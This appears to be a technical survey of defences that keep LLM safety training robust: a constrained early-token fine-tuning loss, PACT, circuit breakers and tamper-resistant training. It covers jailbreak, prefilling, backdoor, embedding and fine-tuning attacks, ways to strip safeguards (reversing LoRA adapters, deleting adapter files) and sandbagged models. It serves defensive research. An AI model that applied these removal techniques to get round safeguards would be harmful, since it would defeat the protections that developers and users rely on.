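The main comparison is between ordinary fine-tuning without warmup and fine-tuning with both warmup and the constrained loss. ASR falls from 88.9% to 4.6% for harmful examples and from 90.9% to 10.9% for the triggered backdoor. These are relative reductions of 95% and 88%, compared with 38% and 12% for recovery training. ASR falls similarly on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, from 81.6% to 1.9% for harmful examples, from 83.6% to 9.1% for identity shifting and from 82.3% to 1.9% for the triggered backdoor.

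The constrained loss needs warmup because its weights all start at 1, so the earliest updates are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If those updates are large, they can break the model's refusals before the weights shrink. With the constrained loss but no warmup, the attack success rate was 29.1% for harmful examples and 69.6% for identity shifting.

Warmup also accounts for nearly all of the constraint's apparent benefit on harmless data. With warmup in both runs, the constrained loss lowers ASR only from 3.8% to 3.2% on Samsum and from 3.3% to 3.2% on SQL Create Context. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless datasets left ASR below 3%, so there was little for the constraint to prevent. The evidence for the constraint therefore comes from deliberate attacks, where, with warmup in both runs, it still lowers ASR from 89.4% to 4.6%, from 44.8% to 8.1% and from 80.5% to 10.9%.

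In most cases, constrained fine-tuning lowered task performance only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2's score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 on Samsum and from 99.1 to 98.5 on SQL Create Context. Its loss was larger on the math benchmark GSM8K, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. Gemma lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three tasks.

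### Whether the first five positions matter

To check that the benefit comes from the early tokens, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama-2 runs with the same $\beta$ at every position.

| $\beta$ | Harmful examples, ASR | Identity shifting, ASR | Triggered backdoor, ASR | Samsum score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
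| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
| Larger on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1 everywhere, the results are close to those of ordinary fine-tuning with warmup, as expected from the mathematics. Raising $\beta$ at only the first five token positions lowers the attack success rate on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is strong evidence that, in Llama-2, harmful fine-tuning does its damage largely by changing the opening of the reply.

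Strongly constraining every token was the safest setting, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any fine-tuning. The triggered backdoor attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, against 10.9% with the early-token constraint, which suggests that changes to later tokens contribute to that attack.

### Protecting a training run and protecting a model

The constrained loss makes safety persist through later fine-tuning by keeping predictions for the first few tokens, where safety is concentrated, close to the aligned model's. It can't add token depth, because the reference at every position is the aligned model's own prediction. Forty tokens into a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat usually continues the answer, so a fine-tuned model that matched it perfectly would have the same weakness as well as the same refusals.

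The method also doesn't make the model's safeguard harder to remove, since anyone who holds the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead. A model already fine-tuned with the constraint is probably no better protected against ordinary training, because at best its opening tokens match those of the original, which were easy to change. Qi and colleagues don't report a second round of training without the constraint. They present the method as an extra layer of protection for commercial fine-tuning services, where the company writes the training code and the customer supplies only data.

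*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act during alignment, during the user's fine-tuning or afterwards. The constrained loss acts during the user's fine-tuning. Work on the alignment stage assumes that the provider has much less control. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the provider never sees the customer's data and doesn't know how much of it is harmful, so it has to make the model resilient in advance. Anyone who publishes weights has no more control than this, and tamper-resistant training is an attempt to deal with that problem.

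On a hosted service, the customer still chooses the data. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), counts open fine-tuning interfaces as an inherent risk and cites attacks whose individual training examples look harmless. The constrained loss has an advantage over filtering against such attacks because it applies to every example, so the provider doesn't need to identify the harmful ones. But Qi and colleagues took their three attacks, with small changes, from work that predates the defence. They didn't test an attack designed to get around the constraint, which is weak from the sixth token onwards.

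### Combining the constraint with recovery data

If recovery training extends refusal further into a reply, and the constraint stops fine-tuning from altering its first tokens, combining them might protect the model more than either does alone. Qi and colleagues applied the constrained loss, with warmup, to both the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and the recovery-trained version.

| Fine-tuning data | Constrained, original model | Constrained, recovery-trained model |
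|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Recovery training showed no consistent benefit. Two of the three attacks were slightly more successful against the recovery-trained model, though for the harmful-examples attack the difference was about two replies out of 330. Only identity shifting was less successful, producing roughly 10 harmful replies instead of 27. That attack trains the model to begin by agreeing, which is the situation recovery training prepares it for.

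In the runs without warmup, however, recovery training lowered ASR under the constrained loss from 29.1% to 9.4% on harmful examples and from 69.6% to 28.8% on identity shifting, though it raised ASR on the triggered backdoor from 9.7% to 16.4%. Recovery training seems to help when many attacks succeed despite the constraint, and to add little when few do. The main comparison left so few harmful replies to prevent that it can't distinguish no added benefit from one too small to detect.

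These tests also used ordinary requests. A prefilling test of the recovery-trained model after constrained fine-tuning would be more interesting. That model's late-token behaviour is worth preserving, but a $\beta$ of 0.1 after the fifth token does almost nothing to protect it.

### Retests on newer models

Several groups have since used the constrained loss as a baseline for their own methods, which gives them some incentive to find weaknesses in it. Their results vary widely.

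Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 96% or 97% on all five, while the constrained loss held it between 4.3% and 14.0%. This supports the original finding on much newer models.

The constraint was less effective against the other attacks. With the backdoor trigger present, it cut ASR from 91.7% to 21.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen2.5 models ASR fell only from 90–95% to 42–46%. On the fifth model, Phi-3.5-mini, the backdoor had little effect even without a defence. Identity shifting was a weak attack in these runs. Its highest ASR was 22.8%, on Qwen2.5-7B, and the constraint lowered that only to 20.2%.

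Goel and colleagues propose varying the constraint by example instead of by position. They score how risky the current batch is, using either a classifier that reads the model's activations or a second language model as judge. When the score is high, they increase the penalty for departing from the aligned model. On the four models where the backdoor worked, this left ASR between 3.7% and 18.0%.

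The benefit of the constrained loss also depends on the share of harmful data. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) used the loss to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca with Qi and colleagues' $\beta$ settings. The rate of harmful replies was 18.5% with no harmful examples in the data, 52.3% when they made up 10% and 68.3% when they made up 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 71.5%, 92.5% and 96.5%, so the relative reduction fell from 74% to 29%. The loss also did little for a model that was unsafe to begin with, because it can only hold a model near its reference.

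Tasks with very short answers pose another difficulty, because a label of one or two tokens falls entirely within the positions that the constraint protects most. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that a baseline it calls DeepAlign cut the average harmful score from 70.7 to 23.7 but did worse on two classification tasks. The paper suggests that direct constraints on output probabilities caused this loss.

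### Constraining chosen tokens at every position

Wang and colleagues constrain particular words wherever they might occur in the reply. Their method, PACT, first compares the probabilities that an aligned model and its base model give to each token, averaged over every position in the aligned model's refusals. It keeps the 50 tokens whose probability is most increased in the aligned model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but".

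To test whether these tokens matter, they intervened on Qwen2.5-7B as it generated replies to harmful requests. Making the 50 tokens more likely at every step cut ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%. Making the tokens more likely is evidently enough to produce refusals, but the model still avoided harmful answers more than half the time without them.

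During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty to the ordinary loss. At each position of the reply, the penalty pulls the probabilities of only the 50 tokens towards the aligned model's, with more weight on tokens with larger gaps. Wang and colleagues also had to address the aligned model's own low token depth. On a harmful training example, the aligned model's prediction is conditioned on the harmful answer so far, which can lower its probability of refusing. They therefore mix in a second prediction from the aligned model, made without the user's request in its input, and give it the most weight early in the reply.

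They tested both methods with 4,500 GSM8K problems and 500 harmful examples. The table shows ASR on HarmBench, with GSM8K accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary | Constrained early tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% (81.7%) | 80.0% (56.0%) | 29.5% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% (75.6%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 0.0% (75.8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% (46.4%) | 34.5% (43.7%) | 4.0% (44.2%) |
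| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% (75.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

With the early-token constraint, Qwen2.5-7B complied with most HarmBench requests, and its mathematics accuracy did not rise above the 56.6% it had before training. Llama-3.1-8B ended at 78.5% under the same constraint, whereas Goel and colleagues report 4.3% for the same loss and model size.

Part of that discrepancy may come from the test set. With the same judge, the same constrained Qwen model complied with 80.0% of requests on HarmBench but only 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, those are reductions of 15% and 85%. Training length may also contribute, because the constraint slows change but doesn't prevent it. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning attack with harmful examples took around 40 or 50 updates in batches of 64, while Wang and colleagues' stated settings, with batches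 of two, imply about 7,500 updates.

PACT's ablation only partly supports its explanation for why it works. After fine-tuning on AG News, a news-classification task, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the reference prediction made without the user's request lowered it to 10.5%. The choice of tokens helps, but most of the gain on this benchmark came from correcting the reference prediction.

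### Prefilling after constrained fine-tuning

PACT might preserve or even add some ability to recover mid-reply, because it constrains every position and uses a reference less affected by the harmful request. Wang and colleagues' main experiments don't include prefilling, and their analysis of how training changes the safety tokens covers only the first four positions.

Bhatt and colleagues ran a prefilling test on the early-token constraint, using Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. The rate of harmful replies rose steadily with the number of harmful tokens placed at the start, and both the base model and the constrained one degraded quickly. This is expected from the form of the loss. The constraint helped against harmful fine-tuning but showed no sign of increasing token depth, though the evidence comes from one small model.

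Their own method, AWARE, resisted prefilling much better. During fine-tuning, a second language model scores several of the model's replies to each request, and the training favours the safer ones. When nearly all the replies to a request score badly, AWARE trains the model to refuse it. Refusals written for the particular request held up better under long prefills than a stock phrase did. AWARE adds new safety training to the customer's run, whereas the constrained loss only preserves the existing safety training. AWARE also gave fewer harmful replies to ordinary requests, 34% against 52% at the 10% setting, so some of its lead under prefilling may reflect better refusal in general.

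## Representation rerouting and circuit breakers

Representation rerouting (RR) acts on the activations from which a model computes its token probabilities, whereas recovery training and the constrained loss act on the probabilities themselves. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training makes a model likely to refuse but leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful text, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. RR is meant to make those states useless, so that the model breaks down when it begins to write something harmful. Zou and colleagues call safeguards of this kind circuit breakers.

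### The training procedure

RR needs two sets of text. The *circuit-breaker set* contains harmful requests and replies, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safeguards. They dropped examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. The *retain set* contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, the alarming but harmless requests in XSTest and, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, examples of refusals.

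The training compares a frozen copy of the original model with the copy it is changing. Both read the same text. Let $h(x)$ be the original's activations on text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $h'(x)$ those of the changing copy. With $x_s$ from the circuit-breaker set and $x_r$ from the retain set, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

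The fraction in the rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss starts at 1, because the two copies begin identical, and falls as the changing copy's activations on harmful text turn away from the original ones. Taking the maximum with 0 (ReLU) keeps the loss at 0 beyond a right angle, so it doesn't push the activations any further. An activation pointing the opposite way would still lie along the original line, and a later layer could in principle recover the information by reversing the sign.

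The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two vectors, so it penalises changes in both length and direction. The rerouting loss ignores length, but Zou and colleagues found that activations on harmful text often became much longer after training.

The total loss is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, and the two weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

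$$c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 5. Training mostly disrupted the harmful activations at first, then put increasing weight on preserving everything else.

Training updates only LoRA adapters, which replace a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank. Zou and colleagues put adapters on every linear layer in blocks 0 to 20 of the model and computed the rerouting loss at blocks 10 and 20. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

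Strong refusals make harmful activations harder to find, because when Llama-3 reads a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, its activations may partly reflect its tendency to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that kept the harmful answer but left out the request. This lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Removing the refusals from the retain set lowered it to 0.6%, but reduced the model's general ability.

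Representation rerouting can also push harmful activations towards random vectors instead of away from their original values. On Llama-3, two of the three versions tested didn't converge, and the third had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 9.7%. On Mistral-7B, random targets gave slightly lower ASRs than the cosine loss but reduced general ability more.

### Why token position shouldn't matter

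The rerouting loss applies throughout both the request and the reply. If it works as intended, the model should be unable to continue a harmful answer at token 5 or at token 500, because any continuation depends on activations that training has disrupted. It also shouldn't matter whether the model reached the harmful text through a prefill, an optimised suffix or a disguised request. Zou and colleagues therefore call the method attack-agnostic. They used no attacks in training, but they did use attacks from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the method's settings.

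Rerouting might even work better against a longer harmful prefill, because more harmful text gives it more positions at which to disrupt the activations. Recovery training, by contrast, requires the model to refuse despite the harmful text already in its response, and its success rate falls when that text reaches 500 tokens.

Under attack, a model with circuit breakers may start a harmful reply and then drift into meaningless text before it reaches anything useful, usually without refusing. This affects how token depth should be measured. A judge of harmful content will correctly score the reply as a failed attack, but a keyword count of refusals, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, will score it as a failure to refuse. KL divergence from the base model will probably be high at late positions too, but only because the text is incoherent.

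Zou and colleagues looked for this effect inside Llama-3 by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and comparing activations with and without RR. From layer 10 onwards, the activations diverged while the models were still processing the supplied words. In Mistral, an unusual spelling of the key word delayed the change until after generation had begun. The breaker evidently depends on the model representing the text as harmful, so a disguise that prevents this representation could also stop the breaker from working.

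The range of harms covered also depends on the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each did well on its own category, but results on the other categories varied. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. The models don't seem to have a single harmful state that a few examples are enough to disrupt.

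### Results against attacks on the prompt and reply

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RR lowered ASR under all ten of the conditions that Zou and colleagues tested on HarmBench.

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR with RR | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Fluent rewriting (AutoDAN) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Transferred prompts (TAP-T) | 17.4% | 2.1% | 88% |
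| Rewording by a second model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 60% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 94% |
| Translation into six languages | 19.3% | 3.5% | 82% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 96% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 88% |
| Steering of activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 90% |

The 96% reduction under prefilling is similar to what recovery training achieved on Llama-2. Against optimised suffixes, RR's 94% reduction is well above recovery training's 50% to 71%, though the models and test sets differ. Mistral-7B-Instruct started with much weaker safeguards, and RR lowered its ASR from 95.0% to 4.9% under prefilling and from 88.7% to 11.2% under optimised suffixes.

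The prefilling test was less demanding than the relative reduction suggests. Zou and colleagues started each reply with a sentence that agreed to the request and restated it, and they note that prefills with specific harmful content can be more effective. The test therefore shows that RR protects a reply after a compliant opening, but not what happens after several hundred tokens of harmful text, where the argument for RR is most interesting.

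In a related test, Zou and colleagues forced models to start a harmful action instead of a harmful sentence. They gave Llama-3 a set of 100 harmful requests that involved calling a software function, such as one that sends an email, and made it begin its response with the function's name. The original model complied with 82% of the requests. A version trained with RR, whose training data also included harmful function calls, complied with 14%.

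To test whether changing the activations was necessary, they also trained classifiers to detect harmful activations and stop the reply. On Llama-3, averaged over five conditions, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time against the original model, 9.0% with a linear classifier, 6.8% with a small neural network classifier and 3.1% with representation rerouting. The classifiers and rerouting refused about the same share of ordinary requests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from acting on the whole reply rather than from rerouting. However, the test was easier for the classifiers because none of the attacks were designed to evade them.

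### The embedding attack repeated

Each token enters a language model as a vector called an embedding. An input-embedding attack adjusts these vectors directly and can produce inputs that correspond to no possible text. It requires access to the weights, or at least to the model's internal inputs. Zou and colleagues describe the attack as unrealistically strong, so its 9.6% attack success rate on Llama-3 is one of their more striking results.

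Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the reported robustness because unrestricted attacks of this kind usually have a 100% success rate in other areas of machine learning. They repeated the test on the published models with a different optimiser, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a string of repeated letters, and sampled 20 replies over the course of each attack instead of one.

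| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several replies per request | 100% | 100% |

They hadn't tuned any of the new settings. A manual check of samples found that the automatic judge had wrongly scored one reply as harmful and three as harmless, so it probably didn't inflate the result. The last change makes success easier, since one harmful reply in 20 is enough, but an attacker who has the weights can try as often as they like.

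Schwinn and Geisler point out that the same attack also had a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The result therefore doesn't show that RR makes a model easier to attack. If the attack would also succeed 100% of the time on the original Llama-3, which seems likely, the relative reduction in its success rate falls from 88% to zero.

This matters less for a hosted model, because its users can send only text. Schwinn and Geisler also mention that other evaluators found circuit breakers vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks that disguise the harmful words, but they give no success rates. The original test with human-written prompts used a fixed set, and Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations. Neither result covers a person who adapts to the model's replies over several turns.

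### Garbled replies to harmless requests

A model that breaks down on harmful text could also break down on harmless text that resembles it. Zou and colleagues found little sign of this. With RR, Llama-3's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversational answers out of 10, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Its refusal rate on 500 ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, counting unusually incoherent replies as well as those with refusal keywords. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, had a refusal rate of 20.6% on the same measure.

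*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse side effects. With its circuit-breaker baselines, 77.1% of Llama-3's replies to harmless requests were gibberish, as were 22.1% of Mistral's. Yet the Llama-3 version's MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18.

The choice of requests may explain how both can be true. Wertheizer and colleagues counted garbled replies on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, whereas MT-Bench asks ordinary questions. The Llama-3 baseline's refusal rate on OR-Bench was also 48.6 percentage points lower than the original model's. Presumably RR replaced many of the original model's wrongful refusals with gibberish, which a refusal count misses and which is less useful to the user than a refusal.

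Wertheizer and colleagues propose a competing method, and their baseline may differ from the model that Zou and colleagues published. Even so, a rate of 77% is high enough to affect how the low ASRs should be read. The same Llama-3 baseline had an ASR of 0% against suffixes that Wertheizer and colleagues optimised on other models, but some of that robustness could come from a tendency to break down on anything that looks alarming, harmful or not.

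### Steering against the refusal direction

Weight locality is an off-target measure for RR. Zou and colleagues' activation-steering attack is close to editing the refusal direction out of the weights, though they didn't make that edit or prune their models. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through a model, recorded the differences in its activations and took the main axis of those differences at each layer. They then added a multiple of that axis to the outputs of ten layers to make harmful replies more likely. Arditi and colleagues' method removes a component instead of adding a vector, but both methods try to disable refusal through a single direction per layer or per model.

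Steering raised the attack success rate on the original Llama-3 to 91.2%, higher than any other attack in the comparison, so the model's refusals depended on very few directions in its activations. After representation rerouting, the same kind of attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. On Mistral, the rate was 73.7% without rerouting and 6.2% with it.

This looks like transfer from token depth to weight locality, but probably not because refusal has become more widely distributed. Nothing in RR's training spreads refusal over more directions, and the refusals in Llama-3's retain set help keep the model's activations the same when it refuses. More likely, steering still disables refusal and the model begins a harmful answer, which the circuit breaker then disrupts. Because RR adds this second safeguard, disabling refusal is no longer enough for an attack to succeed.

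This still counts as a gain under the definition of weight locality used here, because removing a few directions no longer removes the safety behaviour. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Zou and colleagues steered each model at one fixed strength, and the embedding re-test shows how much a rerouted model's ASR can depend on an attack's settings. Their attack also targeted the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Someone trying to disable the breaker would more naturally target a direction that separates disrupted activations from intact ones.

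AnchorRep, the method of Wertheizer and colleagues, could make this worse. It trains a model's activations on harmful prompts to differ in structure from those of another model, so that attacks developed on one are less likely to work on the other. To keep the model coherent, it also pulls those activations towards a refusal direction computed before training. On Llama-3, this held the ASR for transferred suffixes to 1.1% with no garbled replies. But while RR doesn't specify where harmful activations should go, AnchorRep ties them to one known direction, and removing that direction might undo much of the gain. The main experiments test attacks on prompts and embeddings rather than weights, so they don't show whether it would. AnchorRep also shares RR's weakness to embedding attacks, which still succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests on two 14-billion-parameter models.

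### Fine-tuning after rerouting

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest test of whether RR can be removed. The paper introduced tamper-resistant training (TAR) and compared five safeguarded models before and after fine-tuning. Six people, including Zou, worked on both this paper and the original circuit breakers paper, so the comparison is unlikely to reflect a bias against RR.

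Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each model with five fine-tuning runs, which differed in learning rate, batch size and whether they used warmup. Each run could change all of the model's weights and made ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Ten passes take about 340 updates with a batch size of 16, or 170 with a batch size of 32. After each run, they measured the attack success rate with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench.

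| Safeguard | Starting model | MT-Bench before | ASR before | Mean ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| RR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |

Representation rerouting (RR) had the lowest attack success rate of the five before fine-tuning and the highest afterwards. Its rate was 90% lower than that of ordinary refusal training on the same model before fine-tuning, and 17% higher afterwards. R2D2, which trains against optimised suffixes, and RepNoise, which pushes harmful activations towards noise, started from other models, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 72.5%.

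It is less certain exactly how much worse RR did than the refusal-trained model. In the paper's text, ASR after fine-tuning is above 77% for the refusal-trained model, RR and R2D2, and 61.7% for TAR, but the table lists 72.5% for the refusal-trained model and 63.9% for TAR. If the refusal-trained model's figure was just above 77%, its gap to RR shrinks from 12 points to less than 8. The paper also reports the means without the results of individual runs, so it isn't clear how consistent the difference was. It is safer to conclude that RR gave no lasting protection than that it made the model easier to fine-tune. Either way, this is dissociation, since RR's large gains under prefilling came with no gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

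The way RR works suggests some likely reasons. Its losses include no term for how the model will respond to further training. Rerouting also makes the model assign very low probability to harmful replies, so fine-tuning on them starts with a high loss, which tends to produce large updates at the positions where the breaker acts. Finally, the adapters cover only blocks 0 to 20, so the blocks above them keep their original weights and can presumably still turn the original harmful activations into harmful text. An attacker would then need to repair only the lower blocks.

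If rerouting replaced $W$ with $W+BA$, a further update of $-BA$, which has the same low rank, restores $W$ exactly. Fine-tuning doesn't have to find this particular update, but its existence means that a single low-rank update is always enough to remove the safeguard.

### A case where fine-tuning failed

One newer result points the other way. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) applied rerouting to models they had trained to hide an ability, and fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the lost performance. Removing the rerouting adapter returned the models to their state before rerouting, which shows that rerouting had blocked the ability without erasing it.

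The two experiments differ in what the attacker has to restore. Tamirisa and colleagues measured whether a model would write harmful text. This mainly requires a change in willingness, since the original model already had the knowledge and fluency. Le and colleagues measured correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning can easily teach a model to answer with a letter, but the answer is right only if the activations that carry the relevant knowledge work again. A partly repaired model might therefore score well on compliance but badly on accuracy.

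The models were already hiding the ability when Le and colleagues rerouted them, so fine-tuning had to undo both the hiding and the rerouting. Without rerouting, fine-tuning recovered essentially all the lost performance, but the two together may be harder to undo than either alone.

Training coverage could matter too, because Le and colleagues rerouted activations for the same kind of question they later tested, whereas RR's harmful examples have to represent everything in HarmBench. Zou and colleagues' results by category show that protection is weaker further from the training data. The models differed in size as well, at 1.5 billion parameters compared with 8 billion. A longer run or another learning rate might also have worked. The test by Tamirisa and colleagues deserves more weight on whether refusal can be removed, because it measured refusal directly and used several attacks.

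If a developer publishes RR as a separate adapter file, anyone can remove the safeguard by deleting the file, without any fine-tuning. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this, because recovering the original weights $W$ from $W+BA$ requires knowing the adapter's update $BA$. But merging helps only if the original weights stay private. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is public, so anyone who wants a version without the circuit breaker can download the original model.

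## Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training accounts for later fine-tuning in its loss, which representation rerouting does not. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. They designed it for developers who publish their weights, and they applied it mainly to knowledge rather than refusal. They wanted the model to lose expert knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not to regain it when an attacker fine-tunes it on text about those subjects.

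### How TAR works

Training has two stages. The first installs a safeguard that doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. For knowledge restriction, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping. It gives each token a fixed random vector and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to point towards those vectors, while ordinary training on other text preserves the rest of the model's knowledge.

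The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It consists of 750 updates, each with four steps:

1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using hazardous text held back from the simulated attack. This loss is low if the attack has failed.
3. It estimates how to change the original weights so that the same attack would fail more badly.
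4. It combines this change with one that preserves the model's other abilities, updates the original weights and discards the copy.

The second stage as a whole minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after the simulated attack. For biosecurity, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had before the second stage.

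Step 3 is the difficult one, because the loss depends on the original weights through all 64 steps of the attack. If $\Delta(\theta)$ is the total change that the attack makes, the attacked weights are $\theta'=\theta+\Delta(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=\left(I+\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

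The matrix $\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$ describes how a small change in the starting weights would alter the whole attack. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is too many to compute for a model with 8 billion parameters. TAR treats this matrix as zero, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. This first-order approximation comes from meta-learning, where researchers usually want starting weights from which a model learns a new task quickly. TAR uses it to find starting weights from which the attacker's task is hard to learn.

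To save computation, TAR also measures the loss at intervals along each simulated attack, such as every four steps, and treats each point as a separate, shorter attack.

### Maximising entropy instead of cross-entropy

The tamper-resistance loss has to define what a failed attack is. Earlier work maximised the attacker's cross-entropy, which an attacker minimises when fine-tuning a model. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but then quickly fell, so the defence had blocked only the start of the attack.

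They had more success maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that maximum is $\log 128{,}256$, or about 11.76. By the end of training with this objective, the simulated attack failed at every step.

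A model can have high cross-entropy because it is confidently wrong, and a few updates are evidently enough to correct that. High entropy rules out confident predictions of any kind. If the attacked model's predictions are still nearly uniform after 64 steps, the attack has taught it almost nothing about which tokens belong in the text. This plausibly explains the difference, though the evidence is the shape of the loss curves, not a proof.

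The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps in at least one test. During a 1,000-step attack meant to recover biosecurity knowledge, the model's entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps. The attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for the correct token. The same attack undid another unlearning method, LLMU, in fewer than 20 steps.

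Maximum entropy is a poor target for refusal because a model that refuses has to write a coherent reply. TAR instead applies a DPO loss to the attacked model, which rewards it for still preferring refusals to harmful answers. Tamirisa and colleagues note that this loss doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat, which may be why the refusal version gained so little. Its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

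### Results on restricted knowledge

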